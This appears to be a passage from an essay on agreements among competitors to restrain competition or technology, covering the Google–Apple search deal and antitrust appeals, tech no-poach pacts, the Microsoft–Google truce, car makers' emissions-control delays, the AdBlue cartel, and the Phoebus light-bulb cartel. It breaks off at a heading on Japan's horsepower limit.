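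Google and Apple barely need to trust each other, unlike the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. Google pays Apple only as searches arrive, and it can see at once if they stop.

Apple had added a feature to Safari called Suggestions. A person who began typing "running sneakers" might see a link straight to Nike's website and never reach Google's results. Google estimated that this could reduce its Safari traffic by 10% to 15%. In 2016 it obtained a promise from Apple that its use of Google as the default search engine would remain "substantially similar" to what it had been. According to an internal Google document, the purpose was to stop Apple from expanding Suggestions, but Google told the court that it only wanted to prevent Apple from diverting the most profitable searches to firms such as Amazon.

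That clause was the closest the contract came to limiting development, but it concerned the reach of one feature and set no timetable. Apple's executives testified that it had not held them back, and the government could not show that Apple had offered fewer suggestions because of it.

### Did the money keep Apple out?

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020, arguing that it was in effect paying Apple to stay out of search. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but he was more cautious about Apple, saying the contract did not forbid it to build a search engine. Apple also had other reasons not to build one. Giannandrea had warned of a "considerable risk" that Apple would end up with an unprofitable engine that was no better for its users. Eddy Cue, the executive in charge of Apple's services, testified that Apple could have competed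 if it had put all its resources into search, but would have had to drop other projects.

In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's payments discouraged Apple from launching a search engine, but it did not find that Apple would have launched one without them. The payments did not have to be Apple's only or decisive reason for staying out. Under the legal test, they had only to be reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Google's monopoly by keeping Apple out, and Judge Mehta held that they "unquestionably have that effect".

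Google replies that it had the better product. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, says that people use Google because they want to, and points to testimony from Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that they chose it for its quality. Google adds in its appeal brief that the two firms "sensibly chose" the engine that would also earn them the most advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

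Microsoft's attempts to win the Apple contract support Google's argument that it won on quality. In 2015 Microsoft offered Apple 90% of Bing's revenue from the deal, just under $20 billion over five years. It then offered all of the revenue, or even Bing itself. Apple expected about $40 billion from Google over the same period, and Apple's Eddy Cue testified that there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer" because Bing was worse. Google calculated that Microsoft would need to pay Apple 122% of Bing's revenue to match Google's offer.

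Mehta accepted that Google was the best search engine, but he concluded from these talks that if no other firm could ever win the contract, Google was not really competing for it. Nadella thought Apple had mainly used Bing to push up the price Google paid. He questioned whether Google would pay Apple anything if Bing left the market.

Firefox's changes of default search engine came close to an experiment on how much defaults matter. In 2014 Mozilla switched the default from Google to Yahoo, and Google's share of Firefox searches fell from between 80% and 90% to between 60% and 70%. It did not rise above 70% until Mozilla switched back in 2017. Google cites the switch back as evidence that users wanted Google. It is some evidence of that, but Yahoo had also annoyed users by crowding its pages with advertisements to earn the $375 million a year it had guaranteed Mozilla. Most Firefox searches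 went to Google under either default, but around a fifth followed the default, and a fifth of a market this size would have been worth a great deal to any new engine.

### The remedies and the appeals

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying for default positions. Judge Mehta refused both in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) instead bars exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants. Google may not make its payments conditional on keeping a product in place for more than a year. It must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with results and advertisements while they develop their own technology. These terms last six years. Mehta let the payments continue because ending them could do "crippling" harm to some of the firms that receive them.

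Apple can therefore offer another search engine alongside Google's without losing its share of Google's revenue. But it would still lose much of that revenue if it built its own engine and made it the default, so its main financial reason for staying out of search remains.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data-sharing order in the meantime. The Justice Department and the states appealed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues that Mehta should have decided first whether competition could recover without a ban on payments, and that he instead gave priority to the interests of Google's partners. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states'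 warning that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* describes a compromise called Pay for Half, which eight economists, lawyers and technologists have suggested. Google could pay to be the default search engine on no more than half of the devices in each of a partner's product lines. Apple would keep some of its income from Google, and another search engine could bid to be the default on the remaining iPhones. The proposal would help a firm such as DuckDuckGo or an AI start-up more than it would encourage Apple to build its own search engine, since Apple would still earn something by leaving search to others.

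The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The Justice Department noted in its 21 October brief that the court had not yet set a date.

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced a new set of AI models that it had developed with Google, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*). The models run on Apple's devices and on its own private servers. Apple's assistant, Siri, uses them but is not the same product as Google's Gemini assistant (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*). The difference might matter legally, because Mehta's ban on exclusive contracts names the Gemini app but not the models it uses.

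A firm can use a rival's technology without promising to stay out of its market. Mehta observed in 2024 that a firm's decision to buy something instead of making it seldom raises an antitrust problem. He objected to the exclusive terms on which Google paid Apple. Nothing announced in June commits Apple to stop developing models or either firm to slow down.

### Agreements not to recruit engineers

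Apple and Google also cooperated over hiring. In September 2010 the Justice Department accused six firms, including these two, of agreeing in five pairs not to cold-call each other's employees. A cold call is an approach to someone who has not applied for a job. Such calls matter because the best engineers are often not looking for a job, and because even an engineer who stays can use the offer to ask for a raise.

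| Pair | In force by | Who agreed not to call |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Adobe | May 2005 | Both |
| Apple and Google | 2006 | Both |
| Apple and Pixar | April 2007 | Both |
| Google and Intuit | June 2007 | Google only |
| Google and Intel | September 2007 | Both |

E-mails later disclosed in court show how top executives made and policed these agreements. In May 2005 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Bruce Chizen of Adobe that Adobe was trying to recruit Apple's staff while Apple left Adobe's alone. "One of us must change our policy", he wrote. Chizen had thought that only senior staff were off limits. Jobs replied that Apple's recruiters would then feel free to approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen agreed that Adobe would not approach any of Apple's employees.

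Jobs was blunter with Google. In February 2005, after Google had tried to recruit from Apple's Safari team, he called Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Brin told colleagues that Jobs had threatened "war" if Google hired anyone from the team. In March 2007 Jobs complained to Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive and a member of Apple's board, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google dismissed the recruiter, and Jobs forwarded the news to Apple's head of personnel with a smiley face.

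These pacts were easy to keep because the firms could quickly spot breaches. An engineer who got a recruiting call would often mention it to a colleague or manager, and within days one chief executive could be writing to another about it. In repeated-game terms, a firm could cheat for almost no rounds before being noticed. The firms also had many ties that made retaliation damaging and complaints simple. For example, Intel's chief executive sat on Google's board, and Intuit's chairman, Bill Campbell, was an Apple director who also advised Google's leaders.

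Firms that refused to join weakened the pacts. In 2007 Jobs proposed a similar agreement to Palm, a smartphone maker that had hired several people from Apple. Palm's chief executive, Edward Colligan, replied that the idea was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal". Jobs advised him to look at Apple's patents before making a final decision, but Colligan still refused. Facebook also declined to limit its recruiting from Google. In 2010, as Facebook hired away more of its staff, Google raised all salaries by 10%. The raise suggests that Google paid more when a rival was free to approach its employees, though it doesn't show how much the pacts had held wages down.

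The Justice Department treated the agreements as *per se* illegal. They covered all employees, whatever their job or location, and had no time limit, which went well beyond what any joint project between the firms could have required. Google said that it had kept hiring from its partners through job advertisements and referrals, and that nobody had shown any effect on pay. The six firms settled the same day the department sued. They admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but accepted a five-year ban on such agreements, except for terms that a genuine collaboration needs.

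The employees got money only by filing their own class action, which covered more than 64,000 technical workers and added a seventh firm, Lucasfilm, which had a similar pact with Pixar. The workers' expert estimated their lost pay at about $3 billion. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled for $20 million in 2013. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe offered $324.5 million in 2014, but the judge, Lucy Koh, rejected this as too little given the evidence and the earlier settlements. She approved a $415 million settlement in 2015, or about $6,400 for each worker before lawyers' fees.

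Apple and Google were racing each other while their hiring agreement was in force. Google released Android in 2008, and Schmidt had to leave Apple's board in August 2009 because the two firms by then competed in so many areas. The pact may have slowed the spread of know-how between them, since engineers carry much of it from job to job, but it may equally have helped each firm keep its teams together and finish products sooner. Its purpose was to keep good engineers from leaving and to hold down their pay.

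### Microsoft and Google stop going to court

Microsoft and Google also fought over smartphones and search in court and before regulators. Microsoft claimed that Android used its patented inventions, and it collected royalties from phone makers, including more than $1 billion from Samsung in a single year. It sued Motorola in 2010, and Google took over the dispute when it bought Motorola in 2012. Microsoft also complained to the European Commission in 2011 that Google was abusing its dominance in search, and it supported lobbying groups that made the same argument.

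In September 2015 Microsoft and Google agreed to drop about twenty patent lawsuits in the United States and Germany. In April 2016 they said they would also withdraw their complaints to regulators about each other. Both firms had fairly new chief executives, Nadella at Microsoft and Sundar Pichai at Google, and both said they wanted to compete through their products. The firms never published the full terms. According to press reports, they had agreed to try to settle disputes privately, first between their staff and then between the chief executives, before turning to a regulator.

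The truce was easy to verify, since lawsuits are public and word of a regulatory complaint usually gets out. It also saved both sides substantial legal fees and management time. But it had drawbacks for outsiders too, because regulators depend on well-informed rivals to tell them what a dominant firm is doing, and Microsoft knew more than anyone else about competing with Google in search. The European Commission fined Google three times between 2017 and 2019 without much public help from Microsoft.

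The truce did not keep every dispute between Microsoft and Google away from the authorities. Advertisers used a Google tool, SA360, to buy search advertisements on both Google and Bing. In 2019 Microsoft asked Google to let the tool's newest automatic bidding feature work with Bing, as it already did with Google. Microsoft eventually asked for the two chief executives to resolve the matter, but the feature was still missing for Bing in 2023. By then the dispute had come to trial, because a group of states had included the complaint in their own lawsuit against Google in December 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in 2024 that Google "slow-rolled the request". It still rejected the states' claim, because Google had no legal duty to treat Bing equally and the states had not proved that competition suffered.

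By early 2021 Microsoft and Google were quarrelling in public. Microsoft backed an Australian plan to make Google pay news publishers, and in March its president, Brad Smith, criticised Google's power over advertising in testimony to a US congressional committee. Google accused Microsoft of opportunism. The truce ran out in April and the firms did not renew it.

During the truce, Google and Microsoft kept competing in search, office software, cloud computing and AI research. After it lapsed, they resumed their complaints about each other. Nadella testified for the government in the search trial in 2023, and in 2024 Google complained to the European Commission about Microsoft's licensing terms for cloud customers.

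## Car makers' agreements on exhaust-cleaning technology

American car makers agreed in the 1950s and 1960s on dates before which none of them would release exhaust-cleaning equipment, and three German car groups agreed to limit a similar technology after 2009. None of the pacts over search and smartphones set such a date. The car makers were delaying a remedy for a danger, unlike most people who call for restraint, who want to delay dangerous technologies.

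### A device that sells no cars

Los Angeles had its first severe smog in 1943, and some people took it for a Japanese gas attack. Around 1950 the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked out how it formed. Sunlight makes hydrocarbons (unburned fuel from engines) react with nitrogen oxides to produce ozone and a brown haze. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, began writing to the car makers to ask what they would do about the smog. Ford answered that exhaust vapours soon dispersed and caused no problem, according to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*.

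That December the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built nearly all American cars and trucks, set up a committee to study exhaust. Its engineers visited Los Angeles the next month and came home convinced the smog was serious, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions law. The association surveyed Los Angeles traffic and designed a standard driving test, which California used as the model for its own. In 1959 General Motors (GM) told the committee that the crankcase, the housing below the cylinders, emitted far more pollution than anyone had assumed.

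The car makers had little reason to use what they learned, because a buyer who pays for a cleaner car still breathes the exhaust from everyone else's. A GM researcher wrote that developing exhaust controls "cannot be justified on a business basis" unless a law required them. Without such a law, the firms would probably not have raced to develop them. But if one firm showed that a device worked, California could require the others to install it, and the first firm would have a head start. The agreement protected the car makers from that risk.

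### The 1955 licence

Most of the evidence about the pact comes from a Justice Department memorandum that recommended criminal charges. Congressman Phillip Burton obtained a copy and published it in the Congressional Record (1971). The memorandum presents the prosecutors' case, and no court tested its claims, but it quotes the companies' minutes and letters and sworn testimony to a grand jury.

In 1955 the car makers signed a cross-licence that let each use the others' patents on exhaust devices for free. If a company bought a patent for more than $300, any other company that wanted to use it had to share the cost. If a company agreed to pay an outside inventor a royalty, the others could have the same rate. When a juror asked about an inventor who had accepted ten cents per device from one company, the association's patent manager agreed that ten cents would then be the most any of them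 would pay, but pointed out that the inventor would sell many more devices.

Inventors also had to let the association's committee examine their ideas. The companies removed this rule from the contract in 1957, but engineers from American Motors and GM testified that the practice continued.

A firm that solved the problem therefore gained no lead over firms that had done nothing. In April 1955, one member of the association's patent committee asked whether competition might bring faster progress. According to the minutes, the committee thought joint action was the only satisfactory course "from the standpoint of public relations". The prosecutors also found that the companies had no significant patents to share, and concluded that the licence was mainly a means of delay.

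### Agreed dates

In 1957 Ford annoyed its rivals by publicising an experimental catalyst. Charles Heinen of Chrysler complained most strongly and more or less called the publicity a broken promise. In January 1958 the companies' engineering vice-presidents endorsed a single announcement and a common adoption date for any smog device.

The crankcase valve was the first test of the policy. It draws escaping gases back into the engine, which burns them. It cost the customer about $10, and some military vehicles had used it since before the Second World War. The 1955 licence did not cover crankcases, so GM could have fitted the valve on its own and advertised it. Instead, the companies extended the licence to crankcases and agreed to fit the valve to all 1961 models sold in California. One reason for announcing this early, according to an American Motors memorandum, was that it might slow down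 the state's regulators.

Buyers in the rest of the country did not get the valve until the 1963 models. In January 1961 American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit it nationally on 1962 models, but no company did. A Ford engineer saw no obstacle, and Chevrolet's chief engineer wrote that GM's divisions could do it, though unwillingly, if the company ordered them to. In June the association asked its members for every reason they could find against fitting the valve, and a GM engineer noted that it was "looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". The companies agreed to fit the valve nationally that December, after a senator and the federal health secretary threatened legislation.

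The Congressional Record attributes this to the pact, but Ford's later behaviour suggests that the pact was only part of the reason. According to Ate Up With Motor, Ford removed the valve from most of its cars during the 1964 model year, except in states that required it, and did not put it back until 1965. Ford was therefore willing to omit the valve even when its rivals were fitting it. Some of the other companies might also have waited for a law, even without an agreement.

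### Chrysler breaks ranks

A 1960 California law required exhaust controls on new cars starting one year after a state board approved two suitable devices. A car maker that submitted a working device therefore brought the deadline closer for itself and its competitors.

By about 1962 Chrysler had its Cleaner Air Package, which used a leaner fuel mixture and different spark timing, so the car needed no separate equipment to treat the exhaust. In 1961 a visitor from the chemical company Du Pont asked Chrysler's Heinen why the company did not seek California's approval, and Heinen replied that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler if it did. A 1962 American Motors letter passed on a suspicion that GM, which spent far more on smog research than anyone else, was threatening to drown out Chrysler's publicity with its own unless Chrysler slowed down.

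The companies could easily detect when one of them broke the agreement, because a firm gained nothing from a cleaner car unless it told someone, but punishing the firm was harder. Chrysler applied for state approval in October 1963 and in 1964 sold Los Angeles County about 1,000 cars with the package. County officials said they would buy no Chryslers without it for their fleet of 4,000 vehicles. A Chrysler executive assured Ford that his company was sorry and wanted to cooperate again, but Ford's president thought Chrysler was "playing us as suckers". Ford soon offered the county cleaner cars of its own, so one customer's concern about exhaust had been enough to start some competition.

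The association still tried to hold back the rest of the market. In January 1964 its engineering committee set a goal of meeting California's exhaust standard with the 1967 models, a year later than the law was likely to require, and the companies announced that target in March. In June the state board approved four devices, all from outside firms, which triggered the requirement for 1966 models. In August the four largest car makers said they would fit exhaust controls to most of their 1966 California cars after all.

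That quick reversal is strong evidence that the companies had chosen 1967 for convenience. The outside firms had brought the deadline forward because they were not parties to the agreement and wanted to sell devices, but they gained nothing because the car makers used their own systems. California's health department reported in 1967 that the rejection of outside technology had removed much of the car makers' incentive to develop more.

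The new controls also worked badly. In tests of 532 cars from the 1966 model year, more than half exceeded a state limit, and emissions of nitrogen oxides had risen. The car makers blamed poor maintenance. Their earlier claims that the technology was not ready were self-serving, but these results gave the claims some support.

### The suit and the defence

S. Smith Griswold, the county's air pollution officer, said in a 1964 speech that the joint programme had guaranteed that no manufacturer would break ranks. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told him that this might be an antitrust offence, and also briefed the Justice Department. A grand jury heard evidence for eighteen months. The department's trial lawyers wanted a criminal case, but the department usually kept criminal charges for clear offences such as price fixing. On 10 January 1969 it filed a civil suit instead, accusing the four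 largest car makers and their association of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and fitting pollution controls and in buying patents on them.

The car makers denied any wrongdoing. The federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution, as TIME reported at the time. Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the kind of joint effort the government said it wanted. Lloyd Cutler, the association's lawyer, told the court that he knew of no earlier case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem.

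Cutler had a point about the sharing, since the driving test and the crankcase research helped everyone, and in 1967 American Motors was able to adopt Chrysler's package without paying a royalty. But companies can share a device without all waiting for the slowest to be ready to use it. The association's patent manager gave the best defence of common dates. He said they sometimes pushed slow companies to act sooner than they wanted, but conceded that they could also make the others wait.

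The two sides settled in September 1969, and the court approved their consent decree at the end of October. The decree ended the cross-licence and banned further agreements of this kind, but the companies admitted nothing. States and cities asked to join the case, hoping to force a trial or an admission that would help them claim triple damages. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970), the judge refused because letting them join would have delayed or wrecked the settlement. He left the grand jury's evidence with the Justice Department, where claimants could seek it by subpoena.

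In 1981 the Justice Department and the car makers agreed to loosen the decree. Judge Jesse Curtis set that deal aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981) because the department had skipped the procedure for changing a decree. The next year he approved another version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). It let the companies do research together but still forbade them to agree to delay a device or to restrict one another's choice of installation dates. The modified judgment expired after five years.

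### What the private suits established

Many states and cities sued the car makers. An appeals court ruled in 1973 that the plaintiffs could not claim damages on behalf of their citizens but could seek other remedies, so they asked a judge to make the companies fit controls to old cars at their own expense. They alleged, for example, that the companies could have fitted the crankcase valve from the 1960 model year, three years before they did so nationwide.

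No court decided whether the car makers had agreed to delay the technology. Judge Manuel Real (1973) noted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue and that the companies had not conspired to keep outside firms from making or selling devices. He therefore assumed for the sake of argument that there was such an agreement, but held that antitrust law could not provide the remedy, because its purpose is to protect competition and smog is a nuisance that cars cause. He also observed that the cross-licence was not illegal in itself.

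An appeals court agreed. Judge Duniway (1976), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, wrote that a court could order a remedy for an ongoing antitrust violation or for lasting damage to competition. The states had admitted that the pact ended in 1969 and that the companies were now "competing like crazy" in pollution control. The remaining harm was dirty air, which the statute did not cover.

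The length of the delay can therefore only be inferred. The companies' documents suggest that the pact delayed the crankcase valve by about a year outside California, and that an attempt to delay exhaust controls by another year failed. They cannot show what the companies might have invented if each had expected to profit from a better device, and losing those inventions could have done much more harm than the delay to the valve.

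### AdBlue and the legal minimum

Almost forty years after the modified decree, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, distinguished joint research from joint limits in much the same way. Its case concerned diesel cars, which produce large amounts of nitrogen oxides. Many inject AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with the oxides in a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

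Injecting more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner, up to a point, but empties the tank sooner. For example, a car with a 16-litre tank that uses one litre every 1,000 kilometres can go 16,000 kilometres between refills, and a garage might refill it at a routine service. If the car injects 50% more, the tank lasts only about 10,700 kilometres, so the driver has to refill it between services or the maker has to fit a bigger tank. A maker that offered a larger tank could therefore compete on either refill range or cleaner exhaust.

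Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed exhaust-cleaning technology at regular technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014. The Commission found that they had agreed on the sizes and refill ranges of AdBlue tanks and on an estimate of average AdBlue consumption. All of them had the technology to clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, but each learned that the others did not plan to, so it could also stop at the minimum without falling behind them.

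In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, a total of about €875 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Under this leniency rule, a member of a secret pact can gain by confessing first as well as by cheating on the pact.

The European Commission fined the car makers solely for limiting technical development, which the EU's founding treaty lists among the forbidden aims of an agreement between firms. They had not fixed prices or divided markets. The Commission had never before punished a cartel on this ground alone, so it cut the fines by 20%.

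The Commission did not object to the engineers standardising the filler neck so that drivers could refill any car from the same nozzle, discussing quality standards for the fluid, or working on shared software for dosing it. This cooperation left each firm free to clean its exhaust as thoroughly as it liked, whereas the agreements on tank size and range removed that freedom, or at least the reason to use it.

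Volkswagen objected that the firms had never put the content of the talks into practice, so no customer had suffered. BMW said that the talks had not influenced its products. The Commission did not have to rebut these objections, because under EU law an agreement whose object is to restrict competition is illegal whatever its effects. As in the American case, nobody established how much cleaner the cars would have been without the agreement. The cartel was separate from Volkswagen's use of software to cheat on emissions tests, and the Commission had no sign that the firms had coordinated that cheating.

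### Inquiries into promises to be cleaner

American antitrust officials have since questioned car and truck makers about their promises to cut emissions. Since 1967 federal law has allowed California, alone among the states, to seek permission to set stricter emissions standards for new vehicles. In 2019 the Trump administration planned to end California's power to set greenhouse gas standards and to freeze the federal standards at their 2020 level. That July Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached an understanding with California's regulators to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars nationwide by 3.7% a year from the 2022 to the 2026 model year.

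The Justice Department opened an inquiry within weeks, concerned that four competitors might have agreed among themselves on what kind of cars to sell. This resembles the AdBlue case, since rivals who promise the same level of cleaning have one less thing to compete over. But the German firms had in effect agreed on a maximum level of cleaning, while the California terms set a minimum that any of the four could exceed. A minimum can still hurt buyers by removing cheaper, dirtier cars from the market.

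The companies mainly argued that each had made its promise to a state, not to its rivals. American antitrust law lets competitors lobby a government together, and it usually lets a state restrict competition as part of its own policy. The Justice Department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action, so no court ruled on the defence. John Elias, a career official in the department's antitrust division, told Congress that June that the division's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The division's head, Makan Delrahim, had denied any political motive. In August 2020 California signed separate contracts with each of the four companies and with Volvo.

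In July 2023 the largest truck makers and their trade association joined California in the Clean Truck Partnership. The state relaxed some of its rules on nitrogen oxides and promised more notice of new ones. In return, the manufacturers promised to meet California's standards, including its sales requirements for zero-emission trucks, even if someone successfully challenged the state's authority to set them.

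That last promise made the partnership hard to defend. While the standards were law, the truck makers were only promising to obey them. But in June 2025 Congress and the president revoked the federal permission on which the main truck rules depended, which left competitors jointly promising something that no valid regulation required. The Federal Trade Commission investigated the promise as a possible agreement to limit the supply of diesel trucks. It closed the case that August, after Daimler Truck, Volvo, Paccar, International and the association had declared the partnership unenforceable and pledged not to make another like it.

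The four truck makers also sued California that month to escape its rules. In October the state sued them for breaking the contract.

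## Agreements to cap the life of light bulbs and the power of engines

When Chrysler broke with the other American car makers over exhaust controls, they could complain but had no agreed penalty to impose. The Phoebus cartel of light-bulb makers, formed in 1924, had a written contract, a testing laboratory and a scale of fines, and used them to stop its members from selling bulbs that lasted too long. Japanese and German vehicle makers later capped power and speed without any of these, mainly because they feared that governments would set stricter limits.

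### The Phoebus agreement

Bulb makers had divided up markets before the First World War. The war ended many of those agreements, and factories in several countries expanded to replace lost imports. Bright's history of the business, *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (1949), reports that Osram, a German firm founded in 1919, wanted to avoid a price war with these factories. Osram helped set up a price-fixing union in 1921, but the system had broken down by 1924.

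That December the leading manufacturers signed a much fuller contract in Zurich. The signatories included Osram, Philips of the Netherlands, Compagnie des Lampes of France, Tokyo Electric and the main British firms. Phoebus S.A., a company in Geneva, administered the contract and gave the cartel its name. Until the Second World War the cartel controlled 80% to 90% of Europe's bulb production.

General Electric (GE), the world's largest bulb maker, did not officially join Phoebus. Its European representative, a Mr Woodward, negotiated the contract and signed it provisionally, but GE's international subsidiary did not ratify his signature, according to Forman's (1949) judgment in the American antitrust case *United States v. General Electric Co*. Several of GE's foreign subsidiaries did join, and GE owned shares in most of the big members, including about 21% of Osram by 1940. Woodward, who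 became Phoebus's general counsel, saw nothing improper in the contract because it covered only business outside the United States.

The contract reserved some countries for a local manufacturer and left the others open to every member. It allotted each member a percentage of sales in each territory, based on the member's existing market position, and members that sold more paid a penalty. A tribunal settled disputes. Members shared technical knowledge and promised not to help any manufacturer outside the cartel.

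The threat of retaliation kept firms out of each other's territories. In 1937 an executive at Sylvania, which made bulbs under licence from GE, explained that GE would not let it export because if Sylvania sold in a European firm's territory, that firm could claim the right to sell in the United States. Ten years earlier, Woodward had advised GE to let its rival Westinghouse export for a while, because this would "scare the European competitors into being good toward us".

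### Why a long-lived bulb gives less light

Woodward also reported that the members had adopted GE's formulae for "the economic life of lamps". Bulb makers have to balance how long a bulb lasts against how much light it gives for the energy it uses. A bulb glows because current heats its tungsten filament. A hotter filament turns more of the energy into visible light, but the tungsten evaporates faster, until the filament becomes so thin in places that it breaks.

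As a rule of thumb, a bulb's life varies inversely with the seventh power of its light per watt, so doubling the life reduces the light per watt by roughly 9%. GE's bulbs fit the rule fairly well. In 1933 it cut the rated life of its 100-watt bulb from 1,000 hours to 750, and the output rose 3.5%, from 14.4 to 14.9 lumens (units of light) per watt. The rule gives an increase of about 4%, although some of the actual increase came from ordinary yearly improvement.

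Suppose a household wants the light of a 60-watt, 1,000-hour bulb for 2,000 hours. Two such bulbs use 120 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A single 2,000-hour bulb needs about 66 watts to give the same light, so it uses about 132 kilowatt-hours. The household buys one fewer bulb but uses about 12 more kilowatt-hours. In 1946, the list price of a 60-watt bulb in the United States was 11 cents. If both kinds cost the same, the long-lived bulb saved money only where electricity cost less than about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and most households paid much more than that.

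In Europe the case for short-lived bulbs was weaker, because the cartel kept prices very high. The more a bulb cost, the more customers gained from one that lasted, but the cartel's standard made long-lived bulbs harder to find.

### Tests, fines and cheating

Each member of Phoebus had a reason to cheat on the standard. A longer-lasting bulb could win it customers at once, while the lost replacement sales came later and were shared by all members. The sales quotas reduced this temptation because a firm that won too many customers had to pay a penalty, but the cartel also checked the bulbs.

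Members sent samples to a central laboratory in Switzerland and paid a fine if the bulbs lasted longer than 1,000 hours, according to Today I Found Out's *The Great Light Bulb Conspiracy*. A table from 1929 set the fines, in Swiss francs, by the number of extra hours. Compliance was easy to verify because anyone could buy the bulbs in a shop and test them. Burning a bulb continuously for 1,000 hours takes about six weeks, so a member that cheated could not expect to go unnoticed for long.

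One way to cheat was to sell bulbs designed for a higher voltage than the customer's supply. A bulb's life varies inversely with roughly the thirteenth power of the voltage, so a 230-volt bulb lasts nearly 80% longer on a 220-volt supply, though it is dimmer. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, warned another cartel executive that members would slip back into making long-lived lamps if they ignored voltages.

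According to Today I Found Out, the average life of the members' bulbs fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,200 in 1933. Electronic Design's *Now It Comes to Light* (2014), which draws on an article by the historian Markus Krajewski, puts the earlier life at 1,500 to 2,000 hours. Both accounts are second-hand, but both describe a large fall. Enforcement seems to have been slow, since the average was still a fifth above the standard after eight years.

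### Did the standard cheat buyers?

Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission considered this charge in a 1951 report on electric lamps and dismissed it as misconceived. According to the passage from the report in *Phoebus cartel*, manufacturers had designed ordinary bulbs for a minimum average life of 1,000 hours before Phoebus existed and still did so in 1951. The commission reasoned that no single lifespan could suit every user, so any standard had to be a compromise.

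American practice supports the commission's view of the 1,000-hour life. GE and its licensees had rated most of their bulbs at that life since 1911. Bright thought that an even shorter life would have been cheapest for many users, and that manufacturers had chosen a longer one to spare people the nuisance of changing bulbs.

But a minimum average of 1,000 hours allows a firm to sell a bulb that averages 1,800, and Phoebus fined firms for selling such bulbs. The commission also had little evidence against the manufacturers. It noted that nobody who gave evidence had made the accusation, while the manufacturers had told it that 1,000 hours was the best compromise.

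The more convincing complaint is that buyers lost a choice. A long-lived bulb makes sense on a high ceiling or where electricity is very cheap. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) observes that markets usually offer both cheap, lower-quality products and more expensive, better ones. Bright found that GE made long-lived bulbs to order for railways and utilities but would not add them to its standard range. In Britain, the Electric Lamp Manufacturers' Association, whose leading members had belonged to Phoebus, vetoed bulbs that lasted longer than a specified limit, according to The Spectator's *E Luce Luceillum* (1951).

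Internal documents from GE also show that a manufacturer might shorten a bulb's life to sell more bulbs. GE's flashlight bulbs once outlasted three batteries. The company cut this to two, and in 1932 its engineers studied a cut to one, which it expected to raise sales by about 60%. GE argued that customers would get a brighter beam, and it sold the new bulbs at a lower price alongside the old ones. Forman accepted that brighter bulbs have shorter lives, but he concluded that GE's main concern had been profit and that its power to decide how long the whole industry's bulbs lasted was "an attribute of monopoly". His finding covered GE's conduct in America, not whether Phoebus had chosen the wrong number of hours.

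The British commission was more worried about prices and quotas. According to the official summary in Hansard (1951), members of the manufacturers' association supplied about 60% of Britain's bulbs at common prices and paid penalties if they increased their share at one another's expense. The commission found that prices had been unduly high before the war but were mostly moderate by 1951. It wanted to end the quotas but would have let the firms keep common prices if those prices were reasonable and every firm charging them could share in the technical knowledge.

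### Outsiders, patents and war

Phoebus could fine only its own members, and its hold on the market weakened after 1930. In 1931 Scandinavian consumer cooperatives founded a bulb maker, Luma, in protest at the cartel's prices. Luma eventually made about 30% of Sweden's bulbs and forced the cartel to cut its prices there. In Japan, Tokyo Electric and the other large firms belonged to the cartel, but about 300 small factories and more than 1,500 household workshops also made bulbs. The workshops made miniature and decorative bulbs for export, and nobody managed to control their prices.

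Patents had been the members' best protection against such competitors, because an outsider needed a licence to make a modern bulb. But Britain's patent on the drawn tungsten filament had been invalid since 1917, and GE's last important patent on the ordinary bulb expired in the United States in 1933. Even so, no new firm entered the American industry afterwards, partly because GE also controlled much of the supply of glass, bases and machinery.

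The members had extended their agreement from 1934 to 1955, but the Second World War put them on opposing sides and made it unworkable. British firms and GE's overseas subsidiaries signed a replacement in 1941, which lapsed in 1945.

### Japan's 280-horsepower limit

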